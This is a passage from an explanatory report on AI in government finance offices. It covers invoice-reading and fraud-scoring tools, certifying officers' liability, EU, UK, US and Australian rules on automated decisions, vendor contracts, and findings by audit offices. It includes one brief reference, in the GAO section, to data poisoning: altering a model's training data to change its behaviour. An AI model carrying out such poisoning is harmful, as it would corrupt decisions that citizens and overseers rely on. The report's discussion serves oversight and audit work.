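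Savings estimates in sales presentations are usually much larger. *Preparing Your AP Team for AI* (Côté, 2026), a set of conference slides, puts manual processing at $12 to $18 per invoice, or $600,000 to $900,000 for this city, without showing where the per-invoice figure comes from. Such figures presumably include chasing managers for approval and settling disputes with suppliers, and much of that work would remain after the software took over the typing. The director should measure the time her own staff spend on each step before and after a trial. She also needs the actual bills, because no city can show that a tool pays for itself without them. A Fresno spokesperson told Fresnoland that the city's actual costs for AI programs were not readily available.

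Unclear value seems to be common with agents too. *Decide before you deploy*, published by CPABC, an association of Canadian accountants, cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, partly because their business value is unclear. Although this is a forecast, it's a good reason to agree before a trial starts what result would end it.

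A tool is not worth running if checking its output properly costs more than doing the work without it, if it produces more accusations than staff can investigate, or if nobody can obtain the records needed to test it. An office shouldn't cut the review to make the tool affordable, because the savings would come from leaving errors undetected. COSO advises considering whether simpler automation would be more reliable, and for many finance tasks, such as catching exact duplicates, it would be.

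Small offices have the weakest case for invoice capture, because the amount of testing required doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of invoices. A town with 2,000 invoices a year would have to check about 520 of them and find no errors to show that fewer than 0.5% were wrong. It would probably do better to ask its twenty largest suppliers for structured electronic invoices and keep entering the rest by hand.

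## Who is legally answerable, and which rules require a human

Laws made named officials answerable for public payments long before finance offices used AI, and those laws still apply when software reads the invoice or scores the claim. Newer rules on AI and automated decisions add duties mainly where a tool affects a person's benefits. Most supplier payments fall outside the newer rules, so the older laws remain the main legal reason for a person to check those payments.

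### The US certifying officer

In a US federal agency, a certifying officer signs each voucher, the document that authorises a payment. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials* makes this officer responsible for the facts in the voucher and its supporting records, the arithmetic, and the legality of the payment. The officer must repay any wrong payment caused by an inaccurate certificate. The Department of the Interior notes in its manual that certifying officers hold no public money themselves and owe only the amount of the wrong payment.

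If a federal park buys the 40 benches and the officer certifies the full $24,000 although the receipt in the file shows 38, she could owe $1,200 for the two missing benches. She can ask for relief on either of two grounds. The first is that she relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth "by reasonable diligence and inquiry". She would probably fail with that receipt in the file, but she would have a good case if the storekeeper had signed for 40. The second is that the agency took on the obligation in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment, and the government received value, but here it received nothing for the two missing benches.

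The statute doesn't mention software, so it is unclear whether a tool's reading of an invoice counts as an official record. Even if it does, an officer who certifies $42,000 because the software swapped two digits could have found the error by opening the invoice. GAO's *B-236141.2* describes officers as responsible for the "existence and correctness" of the facts, which seems to cover an invoice number that a model invented. An officer has a better defence if a fraud model rates a false invoice as low risk and nothing in the file looks wrong. The law therefore requires an effective check, because a signature doesn't protect an officer who could have found the error.

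The statute lets the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, grant officers relief. In 1991 the Justice Department concluded that this violated the separation of powers, and officers now have to petition through their own agency, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Certifying Officer Training*. The agency that bought a tool may therefore also judge whether its employee was right to trust it. Because managers chose the tool, they could be lenient, or could blame the officer to avoid blaming themselves.

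An agency head can have officers examine a statistical sample of vouchers instead of every one when that would save money. Under the U.S. Code's *Auditing and Settling Accounts*, an officer who acts in good faith is not liable for a voucher that went unaudited because of this procedure, provided the agency diligently tries to recover wrong payments. This is a useful precedent for straight-through processing because it shifts the officer's responsibility from each payment to an approved procedure. The rule may not protect an office that lets invoices through on a confidence score alone, since choosing invoices by score isn't statistical sampling. An office that also reviews a random sample of those invoices would be in a stronger position.

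### Accounting officers and council finance directors

Each UK government department has an accounting officer, normally its permanent secretary, who answers personally to Parliament for whether its spending is lawful, proper and good value. An accounting officer who thinks a minister's plan fails these tests can ask for a written instruction to proceed. Accounting officers don't repay wrong payments, but they must explain them to MPs, as Peter Schofield did when he wrote about the Universal Credit Advances model.

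The UK government's *Audit and Risk Assurance Committee Handbook* (2025) makes the accounting officer and the board responsible for the department's system of controls. A committee of at least three non-executives tests the assurances that the officer and board receive, including those about outsourced services. The handbook divides assurance into three lines. For an AI tool, the first line would include a manager's report that clerks checked the invoices. A department with only this line would be relying on the people whose work is in question. The second line would include a separate quality team's sample, and the third would include an internal auditor's test.

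The handbook says that assurance "cannot be absolute" and that committees should report risks the department controls too heavily as well as those it controls too lightly. An accounting officer is therefore answerable for having a sound system of checks, not for guaranteeing each payment. The handbook also gives AI as an example of a subject on which committee members may need training.

England has more specific rules for local councils. The Local Government Act 1972 requires every council to make one officer responsible for its financial affairs. Under the Local Government Finance Act 1988, that officer must be a qualified accountant and must report to councillors if the council is about to spend money unlawfully. The full council must then consider the report within 21 days and generally can't go ahead with the spending in the meantime. The council must also provide the staff the officer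 considers sufficient for these duties. A finance director could cite this staffing requirement when asking for people to test a payment tool, although the duties concern unlawful spending rather than every misread invoice.

The Accounts and Audit Regulations 2015 also require an English council's financial controls to help prevent and detect inaccuracies and fraud, and to divide responsibilities between officers (segregation of duties). A council that let one software agent both create a supplier and pay it would have trouble showing that it had divided that work between officers.

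### What a vendor's contract must provide

A finance director can vouch for a total that software read from an invoice by checking the invoice. She can also confirm that a tool passed a test on a certain date. But unless the vendor supplies evidence, she can't explain why its model gave a grant applicant a high fraud score, or promise that the model will behave the same way next month. She has the most power to demand that evidence before she signs the contract. Government Technology's *Report Offers Guidance for Government on AI Adoption* describes a warning from the US National Academies, a scientific advisory body, against acquiring AI tools without adequate vetting.

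The contract should define the tool by its effect on decisions. The National Academies report covers both systems that make decisions and those that "materially inform or guide decisions". Without a similar definition, a vendor could call its fraud score "decision support" and argue that the contract's safeguards don't apply.

For each case, the city needs a log of the input, output, score, threshold and model version. The city should be able to export the logs and keep them after the contract ends. It needs to keep them for as long as somebody can appeal or an auditor can ask questions, which may be years.

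The city also needs the right to test the tool with its own cases, to let auditors do the same, and to publish the results. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing test results. The duty to give notice of changes should cover any outside company that supplies the underlying model, because an invoice vendor may not control when that company updates the model.

Liability is harder to negotiate. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the illustrative city pays $60,000 a year for its invoice tool, and an unannounced update causes $200,000 in unrecoverable payments, the cap leaves the city with a loss of $140,000. Vendors can fairly object that they don't set the city's threshold or supervise its clerks. A reasonable compromise would be a higher cap for losses caused by the vendor alone, for example by changing the model without notice. Both sides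 would need the logs to establish who caused the loss. Even if the vendor pays in full, the finance director still has to explain the loss to the council.

Secrecy clauses can also lead to lawsuits. Houston's school district used a vendor's secret formula to score teachers and could dismiss them for low scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim proceed because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. A benefits agency that can't show a claimant how it reached a decision could face a similar claim. The contract should therefore let the city disclose what an appeal body or court needs, confidentially if necessary.

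### How AI rules treat three tools

The table shows how five sets of rules apply to a tool that reads invoices, a chatbot that explains tax, and a score used to flag benefit claims as possible fraud.

| Rule | Invoice reader | Tax chatbot | Benefit fraud score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No human check | Must tell users it is AI | Trained people who can overrule and stop it, from December 2027 |
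| EU data protection law | Matters only if the supplier is an individual | Rarely matters, because it informs rather than decides | A person must really decide, unless a law allows automation with safeguards |
| UK data protection law | As in the EU | As in the EU | Automation usually allowed, with human review on request |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Probably outside its strictest rules | Probably outside its strictest rules | Oversight and appeal, if the score is a principal basis for the decision |
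| Australian privacy law | Rarely matters | Rarely matters | Must disclose the automation, but no human check |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list doesn't include reading invoices or answering general tax questions. Since 2 August 2026, organisations have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, but nobody has to check a chatbot's answers.

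The list's entry on credit scoring exempts tools that detect financial fraud. That exemption doesn't extend to the separate entry on public benefits, so a vendor can't use it to claim that every fraud tool is low-risk. A vendor might argue that its score only selects claims for review and doesn't evaluate eligibility. That argument is less persuasive if a flag delays or stops the payment, but the entry's wording leaves some doubt.

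Providers can also exempt a listed system if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people, which a benefit fraud score almost certainly does. The EU's 2026 amendment to the Act simplified registration for exempted systems but kept it mandatory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also notes that providers must still document why they think a system is exempt, and national authorities can ask to see the reasons.

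The Act treats tax more leniently. According to its recitals, which explain how to read the articles, tools for administrative proceedings by tax authorities don't count as high-risk law enforcement systems. A model that selects tax returns for audit would therefore usually not be subject to the high-risk duties, but one that scores childcare benefit claims probably would be, even if the same tax office ran both, as in the Netherlands.

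The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging or the fixed rules in MiDAS. An agency could therefore avoid the Act by using a cruder tool that does more harm.

Where the high-risk duties apply, Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, overrule its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the public body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The body must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them.

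This is close to what Green called "meaningful" oversight and, as he pointed out, trained reviewers can still miss mistakes. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or expressly requires the public body to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. The Act doesn't clearly require seeded tests, but it gives a benefits office good reason to run them, since the office would otherwise struggle to show that its oversight was effective.

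The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as benefit scores, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The reasons given in the amending regulation are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The postponement covers the articles on logs and human oversight, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including design requirements entered into force* (2026) shows. The new date doesn't depend on when the standards are ready, so public bodies shouldn't count on another delay.

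Many systems already in use will have longer to comply. High-risk systems introduced before the deadline generally come under these duties only if somebody significantly changes their design. For older systems intended for public authorities, the 2024 Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

The amendments also weakened the AI literacy duty, which covers ordinary tools such as invoice readers. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy, but now they must take measures to support it. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent.

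Another change should make bias testing easier by letting more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The regulation gives eligibility and risk-scoring tools as an example of the problem.

### Solely automated decisions in EU and UK law

Data protection law can apply to simple rule-based software as well as AI. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a benefit clearly has such an effect. The exception most relevant to governments allows such decisions if a law authorises them and protects the person's rights.

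Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, agencies may try to avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. European regulators have long said that such token involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A benefits office whose employees almost always follow the fraud score could therefore fall under Article 22, even though an employee formally makes each decision.

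The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened this restriction but also defined human involvement more clearly. A decision is solely automated if no human has "meaningful" involvement. When judging this, an organisation must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let that person comment, contest it and obtain human intervention.

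Human review may therefore come after the harm, as in HMRC's child benefit suspensions. A review next month does little for a family that needs the money this week. The safeguard also depends on people understanding the notice and replying, as Michigan's questionnaires did. EU and UK law both require any human involvement to be meaningful, but UK law makes it easier to decide without a human.

Data protection law protects individuals, not companies. If software blocks an invoice from a self-employed gardener, the law may help her, but a company that supplies benches has to rely on its contract.

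### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget replaced the previous administration's AI policy with memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum classifies a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as a person's rights or access to government services. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system out of this category. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact uses, including testing before launch, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, trained operators, suitable human oversight, and human review and appeal for the people affected. They had to stop uses that didn't comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

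These practices could provide a real check, but each agency decides whether a score is a "principal basis", and an official who wants to avoid the work could describe the score as one factor among several. The memo also doesn't set an error rate that reviewers must meet, and it doesn't bind cities.

Black, Hurley and colleagues, of the accounting firm Kearney, write that the memo requires agencies to delegate the acceptance of AI risks to the lowest appropriate level. This makes sense if that level is the payments manager who knows the work. It would be unfair if a certifying officer became liable for errors under a threshold that someone else chose.

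M-25-21 still appears to be in force, but its protection could easily end because the budget office can replace a memo without a vote in Congress. The previous policy lasted only about a year.

### Australia after Robodebt

The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations on departments' websites, and published business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It did not propose that a human make every decision, which seems right because Robodebt's main fault was an unlawful rule.

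The government accepted the recommendation and consulted on a framework in late 2024. A narrower change to privacy law takes effect on 10 December 2026. It requires organisations, including federal agencies, to disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. This covers programs that follow fixed rules as well as AI, so it would have applied to Robodebt, but the disclosure wouldn't have told a recipient that the department had averaged her income.

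Australian social security law lets a computer program make decisions and treats them as decisions of the department's secretary. This makes the secretary answerable for the decisions without requiring anyone to look at the case.

Requiring a human decision can also hurt the citizen. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him settle his tax debt, including interest, with a lump sum. He paid it, and the tax office later demanded more interest. A majority of the court held that the letter wasn't binding because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding.

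### Finance officers' professional guidance

The Government Finance Officers Association (GFOA), which represents finance officers in the US and Canada, has addressed AI largely through training sessions, none of which binds a city or requires a human check. *Ready or Not*, a session at GFOA's 2025 conference, covered how to engage suppliers and understand the risks. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) was a two-hour webinar on AI in core functions such as financial management. An earlier session, *A New Tool for Public Finance*, raised legal, ethical and security concerns.

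According to Cook's slides for OpenGov, GFOA worries that over-reliance on AI could lead future finance leaders to lose the ability to create original insights. The slides add that AI should prompt deeper thinking. This is a vendor's paraphrase, so the exact wording shouldn't carry much weight.

The worry is that a finance director who has never built a forecast may not know what a wrong one looks like. This differs from automation bias, where an experienced clerk may accept a wrong total because she is tired. The director's lack of skill would take years to appear and would be harder to fix. It also has legal consequences, since a person can hardly show reasonable diligence without knowing how to check the work. AICPA & CIMA, which represents professional accountants, similarly describes challenging a machine's output as a matter of understanding how that output is built.

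### Notice, reasons and appeal

Citizens and suppliers need a way to correct a mistake before it costs them money. A useful notice would state what the office believes, the period and amount, the records it used, whether software flagged the case, and how to reach somebody who can change the decision. "Our records show a discrepancy" is too vague. If the notice says "your employer reported $3,000 for March", a worker can respond with a March payslip.

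The EU's AI Act will also give people a right to an explanation when an authority relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision that seriously harms them. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The claimant needs to know which fact to dispute, so a list of the model's weights wouldn't be enough.

US courts have long considered the harm people may suffer while they wait for a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state couldn't stop welfare payments before offering a hearing, because recipients might have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Courts now weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. Measured error rates should matter a great deal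 in that assessment. In the illustrative fraud office, about 86% of flags were wrong, so stopping payments on a flag alone would create a very high risk of error.

Before federal agencies deduct a debt from other money they owe a person, they must also give written notice of the debt, let the person inspect the agency's records, and offer a review within the agency. Those records ought to include the software's output and the data behind it, although a vendor may resist disclosing the model. The royal commission's recommendation gives clearer protection because it would pause recovery until the dispute ends.

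Suppliers have less constitutional protection. In *Lujan v. G & G Fire Sprinklers* (2001), the Supreme Court held that California could withhold payment from a contractor without a hearing, because the firm could sue for breach of contract. But a lawsuit over $1,200 worth of benches would cost far more than the benches. The federal Prompt Payment Act is more practical because it requires agencies to return a defective invoice within seven days with the reasons, and to pay interest on late payments, though generally not while the two sides dispute the amount. A city could adopt the same seven-day rule for invoices that its software holds. It could also pay the undisputed $22,800 for the 38 benches that arrived, while it investigates the other two.

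Someone other than the original reviewer should hear the appeal, and that person should have access to the source documents and the power to pay at once. If the appeal succeeds, the office should refund the money, notify any other agency that received the accusation, and correct the case in its fraud model's training data.

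## What audit offices have found

Audit offices are well placed to test whether a finance office's human check works, because they can usually see records that claimants, suppliers and journalists can't. But most of their AI audits so far have checked whether agencies list their tools, assess the risks and name an owner. Few auditors have measured how often a tool is wrong, and the main audits don't report how many of a tool's errors human reviewers catch.

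### How an auditor tests an AI tool

GAO published its AI Accountability Framework in 2021. Thomas told Congress that it contains 31 practices. They are grouped under governance, data, performance and monitoring, with suggested questions and audit procedures. Human supervision is one of the performance practices. The Netherlands Court of Audit published its own framework the same year. It covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as user accounts, with ethics included throughout.

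Suppose an auditor visits the example city that scores small-business grant applications for fraud. She first asks who owns the tool, who set the threshold and why. She then reads the original files for 50 past applications labeled as fraud in the training data. If ten of the owners had only missed a document deadline, a fifth of those 50 labels are wrong.

To test the tool's performance, the auditor has an investigator re-examine a random sample of applications without seeing the scores, including some that the tool didn't flag. To test fairness, she compares how often the tool flags different groups and how often staff confirm those flags. She checks the list of user accounts against the payroll, in case a former employee can still log in and change the threshold. She picks a few refused grants and tries to reconstruct each decision from the logs. Finally, she looks at how the tool affects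 decisions, including how long reviewers spent on each case and whether they caught errors planted as a test.

| Test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Contracts, policies and interviews |
| Training data | The labelled records and the original files |
| Performance on past cases | Logged scores and independently checked answers |
| Performance on new or altered cases | Permission to run the tool |
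| Differences between groups | Logged scores, decisions and data on the groups |
| Whether one characteristic changes the score | Permission to run the tool, or sight of its inputs and weights |
| User access | Account lists and a record of changed settings |
| Effect on decisions | Approval logs, case files and seeded errors |

Auditors can run most of these tests without access to the model, so a vendor can't block an audit by keeping its formula secret, but missing logs are a bigger obstacle.

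Logged flag rates can show that restaurants are flagged more often, but not why. An auditor who can run the tool can look for the cause by changing one fact at a time. She could take 200 flagged applications from restaurants, change only the trade to "builder", and score them again. If 30 fall below the threshold, the trade itself made the difference in those cases. If none do, the model may still flag restaurants more often because of something many of them share, such as a short lease.

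Access to a model's inner workings is most useful for checking whether it uses a forbidden characteristic. Anyone who could read the list of inputs to the Dutch childcare benefit model would have seen that it included nationality.

### The Dutch audits of 2022 and 2024

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit applied its framework to nine government algorithms that affected people or businesses, from fairly simple rules to more complex models. Only three met all the basic requirements. The other six had weaknesses that included poor control over how well the algorithm worked and risks of bias, data leaks or unauthorised access. The police, the migration directorate and the office for identity data each failed on several points. For instance, the police used software to predict where and when crime was likely but had not checked it for bias.

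The auditors mostly tested safeguards, so an algorithm that passed could still produce wrong decisions. The police's failure to check for bias doesn't prove that their software was biased. The court recommended regular bias checks and clear written agreements about how agencies use algorithms, including algorithms built by outside suppliers. The government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022.

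The court's 2024 audit was broader but less detailed. It surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems, including experiments. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used, and only 5% of the systems were in the public register. For about a third of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether they performed as expected.

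The court also noted that organisations have an incentive not to look too hard for risks, because a high-risk system has to meet stricter requirements. Any law under which agencies classify their own tools has this weakness. An outside auditor could counter it by reclassifying a random sample of the systems that agencies rated low risk.

### The Australian tax office

Australia's tax office uses AI in compliance work, though the country's finance ministry says it does not do so itself. In 2025 the Australian National Audit Office found the tax office's arrangements for governing its AI only "partly effective". The tax office had 43 AI models in production in May 2024 and had not completed data ethics assessments for 74% of them. The auditors also criticised unclear responsibilities and weak monitoring of the models' performance. The tax office agreed to all seven recommendations.

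The audit didn't measure how many taxpayers the models had wrongly selected for attention. A missing assessment may have done no harm, but the tax office had little evidence either way for most of its models, which seems inadequate given that the Robodebt scheme used its income data.

### British tools against fraud and error

The National Audit Office chose its 14 public cases in 2025 largely from examples that finance directors had offered as good practice. Its auditors interviewed the teams and watched online demonstrations, but they did not verify the teams' claims, including those about savings. They also warned that the sample was not representative.

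This weakens the savings as evidence but strengthens the critical findings. Even among tools that departments were proud to show, most looked for wrong payments only after the money had been paid. Preventing wrong payments is harder because it usually needs live data and changes to existing payment systems. If an office has too few reviewers, checks before payment may delay money that people are owed, while checks afterwards may let wrong payments continue.

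Successful trials often didn't become routine either. Of 28 data-sharing pilots against fraud under a 2017 law, 13 concerned one-off spending such as pandemic support and three were still running in June 2025. Of the other 12, which had finished and could have continued, four had become permanent.

Departments had also neglected some cheap and well-tested controls. Payee verification, which compares the name on a bank account with the name the payer expects, is standard in British banking. HMRC was the only central government body that routinely used the government's purchasing agreement for it, although some others were exploring it. The check would stop many frauds involving changed bank details, but not those in which the fraudster has opened an account under a convincing company name. The National Fraud Initiative, which compares public bodies' records every two years, cost each participant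 £1,265. Only 36 of the more than 400 central government bodies in England took part in 2024–25, though some are too small to benefit.

The Department for Education was cautious when it compared over 250,000 new apprenticeships with payroll records. It planned further work on 7% of them, at least 17,500, to find out whether training providers had claimed for people who weren't employed or the two sets of records just didn't match. HMRC could have avoided much of its child benefit trouble by asking a similar question before it stopped the payments.

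The Cabinet Office also complained that it couldn't use information about people's past fraud to protect public money, because a 2014 law bars data matching that suggests only that a person might commit fraud in future. The auditors recommended that the Public Sector Fraud Authority tell Parliament whether the law should change. There is a reasonable case for checking a convicted fraudster's next grant application more carefully. But a looser rule would let an old mistaken accusation follow someone from one agency to another, so it would need a reliable way to correct the record.

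The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee considered the findings in March 2026. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026) reports that the committee found little detail on how or when the government would achieve its suggested savings of £6 billion a year. Departments agree yearly savings targets with the Public Sector Fraud Authority, but the government publishes neither the targets nor the results. The government replied that it was "already delivering". A month earlier, it had announced that it protected £7.53 billion in the last financial year. That figure covers its counter-fraud work in general, so it is little help in judging the effect of AI.

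### State and city auditors

The New South Wales auditor-general counted 357 AI tools in 2025 across 21 of the 26 major state agencies reviewed, according to Mondaq's *NSW Government Bulletin*. The auditor identified barriers including sensitive data, limited AI literacy and the difficulty of connecting AI to existing government systems. The count is useful, but a chatbot that drafts emails and a tool that can stop a payment each count as one tool.

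In 2023, the New York State comptroller examined AI governance in New York City's police, schools, child protection and buildings departments. The auditors found separate and incomplete approaches and no effective citywide framework. The police relied on a federal institute's evaluation of facial recognition software but had not decided what level of accuracy they would accept. A finance office makes the same mistake if it buys an invoice tool based on benchmark results without first deciding how many wrong payments it can tolerate.

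### The UK transparency gap

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments, and many of the bodies they sponsor, to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact directly with the public. Each record covers what the tool does and why, who owns it, what data it uses, how it fits into the decision, and how people oversee it. A program that only reads supplier invoices would probably fall outside the standard.

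The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) criticised departments for having published only 33 records. Global Government Forum reported that the total was 125 a year later, and that just 11 records mentioned fraud in February 2026. The count of 11 is approximate, because a record can mention fraud in passing. The science and technology department, which ran the scheme, admitted that some expected records were missing. Nobody knows how many records there should be, so the share published can't be calculated. The gap is clearly large, though, because the National Audit Office found in 2025 that most analytics tools against fraud and error did not comply with the standard.

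Officials told the auditors that it was sometimes hard to be transparent without helping fraudsters. That concern is reasonable for some details, such as the exact threshold or the facts that trigger a check.

Fraudsters would learn very little from the name of the responsible official, the share of flags that are wrong, or the number of days honest claimants wait. DWP has published the design of its Universal Credit Advances model and its results by group while withholding other details. This shows that a department can disclose a lot without giving away its rules, though it doesn't prove that publication is harmless. A department could also give the sensitive details to the audit office in confidence and publish the auditor's conclusion.

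The auditors had seen few public bodies report how their fraud tools affected different groups of people. They recommended giving fraud teams specific advice on what to publish, and the committee wanted the science and technology department to make sure public bodies complied. The government has since abolished that department.

### GAO on data and staff

Thomas's January 2026 testimony summarised years of GAO's work and did not report a new test of any AI tool. He warned that if wrongly labelled past cases cause too many errors, agencies could spend more time finding the AI's mistakes than the AI saves them. Someone could also deliberately alter the training data to change how the model behaves, which engineers call data poisoning.

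GAO made 47 recommendations on using data analytics against fraud between July 2015 and August 2023, and agencies have sometimes resisted such advice. In 2024 GAO recommended that the Defense Department make analytics part of its fraud strategy. The department disagreed, but in June 2025 it issued a revised strategy directing its components to plan for analytics in certain areas, without explaining which methods they should use or how. At the housing department, incomplete and inconsistent contractor records limited officials' ability to oversee fraud risk in disaster grants, a problem that a better model would not fix.

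Thomas also describes a machine learning tool that the Small Business Administration and its contractor introduced for pandemic loans in November 2020. It rated applications for loan forgiveness by fraud risk and helped clear batches of loans that automated screening had already flagged. Clearing loans this way can spare reviewers many false alarms, but if the tool wrongly gives a bad loan a low score, the loan leaves the queue before anyone reviews it. Thomas didn't give an error rate for the cleared loans.

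Thomas cited long-standing gaps in staff's technical skills. Technology leaders whom GAO consulted in 2021 about a possible federal academy for digital staff said that federal pay was uncompetitive and that many digital specialists wouldn't put up with the slow hiring process. Such an academy would take years to produce anyone who could question a vendor. Agencies that need these skills sooner could train a few experienced payment reviewers to run the sampling tests, which require more knowledge of payments than of machine learning.

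GAO's figures for fiscal year 2025 have replaced the improper payment totals in the testimony, and they include the pandemic venue grants, which Thomas listed as having no estimate. He also said the Social Security Administration's duty to share its full death data with Do Not Pay would expire in December 2026. He asked Congress to make the duty permanent, and bills to do so were already under consideration, so the expiry date may have changed and is worth checking against current law. The Treasury put the net benefit of the first year of sharing at $109 million.

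Congress has partly acted on another GAO proposal, a permanent centre for analysing fraud data. In July 2025 it extended the committee that runs the pandemic analytics centre until September 2034 and widened the committee's remit, but the centre is still neither permanent nor government-wide.

### Questions for audit committees

The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) suggests questions for audit and risk committees, several of which apply directly to a finance office. Committees can ask who is accountable when AI comes embedded in another company's product, and whether management knows how the underlying data was collected and what condition it is in. They can also ask what evidence would make management stop a pilot, and whether management is managing the risk that staff rely too much on automation and lose their own knowledge.

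The guide also warns that outsiders' use of AI may bring public bodies many more submissions, some worthless and others fraudulent in ways that are harder to detect. An accounts department could face a longer queue and more convincing fake invoices, even if the city buys no AI.

These are sensible questions, but a manager could answer most of them well without knowing any error rates. A committee should also ask what share of unreviewed invoices were wrong in the latest random sample, and how many of the errors planted to test them the reviewers caught.

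Committees may lack the skills to challenge the answers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Watchdog Urges Government to Embed Risk Management into Decision Making* (2026) describes a National Audit Office report from November that found skills gaps in evolving areas such as cybersecurity made these committees less effective. In the same report, 58% of the risk professionals surveyed said they were typically brought in too late to shape decisions.

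### Do saved minutes become savings?

The National Audit Office doubts that small time savings add up to large financial ones. Its guide says that promised productivity gains have not yet turned into substantial savings in government or business. Work often has to wait for an approval or a judgement, so speeding up one step may not finish the job sooner.

If software saves 30 seconds on each of the illustrative city's 50,000 invoices, it saves about 417 hours a year, or roughly a quarter of a clerk's job. Split among six clerks, that is about 17 minutes each per day, usually in short gaps between other tasks. The city still pays six salaries, so it saves money only if it reduces hours or overtime. The time is also valuable if the clerks use it to phone suppliers about changed bank details.

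The National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities* describes a more encouraging example, Justice Transcribe, which helps probation officers record meetings. The justice ministry and the probation service estimate that it will save around 450,000 hours a year, equivalent to about 280 full-time jobs at 1,600 working hours a year. Officers also reported better notes and conversations because they no longer had to write while talking.

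In a second case, DWP uses a machine learning model to identify child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down. DWP estimates that the model keeps another 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves staff time equal to 49 full-time employees, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*.

Both estimates come from the tools' owners, and neither is a cash saving, so they are consistent with the auditors' doubt. Saved time seems most likely to be useful when it comes in a single block, as when a probation officer no longer has to write up a long meeting, rather than half a minute at a time for a clerk. The arrears figure is better evidence of public benefit than the staff hours, provided DWP has a fair comparison with what would have happened without the model.

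### Who leads AI adoption in the UK

The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) drew on a survey of 87 public bodies. In autumn 2023, 37% had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it, but only 21% had an AI strategy, according to Think Digital Partners' *AI not widely used in government* (2024).

Two years later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) made much the same criticism. It found no clear plan for achieving the government's digital vision and said that optimistic projections, such as a supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving, undermined the government's credibility. In July 2026, Mian (2026), the top civil servant at the science and technology department, wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about a coordinated programme to improve digital and AI skills.

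By October the government had abolished his department. The Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that the chair was concerned about who was now responsible for digital change, and that the government couldn't publish yearly figures for digital spending because its financial systems didn't allow it. A government can't tell whether its tools save money overall without knowing what they cost.

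Finance officials could fill some of this gap. The auditors saw a "significant opportunity" for government finance staff to gain influence by leading on AI adoption, according to *NAO lauds Government Finance Function for ‘strong foundations’ with 2030 strategy* (Dunton, 2026). But the auditors also warned that poor cost data could derail the finance staff's wider strategy, according to *Watchdog sets out biggest challenges facing UK government finance teams* (Hall, 2026). Finance staff would need to fix that data before they could judge any business case for AI.

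The National Audit Office doesn't seem to have published a separate study of central leadership on AI adoption, and its *Work in progress* page listed none in November 2026. The closest study listed was "AI and productivity in government", due in summer 2027. An update on Carer's Allowance should appear in winter 2026–27.

### Which audits measured results

| Audit | What auditors examined | Did they measure results? |
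|---|---|---|
| Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022 | Safeguards for nine algorithms | Not the error rate |
| Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024 | Survey of 70 organisations | No |
| New York State comptroller, 2023 | Governance at four city agencies | No |
| Australian National Audit Office, 2025 | Governance of tax office models | No |
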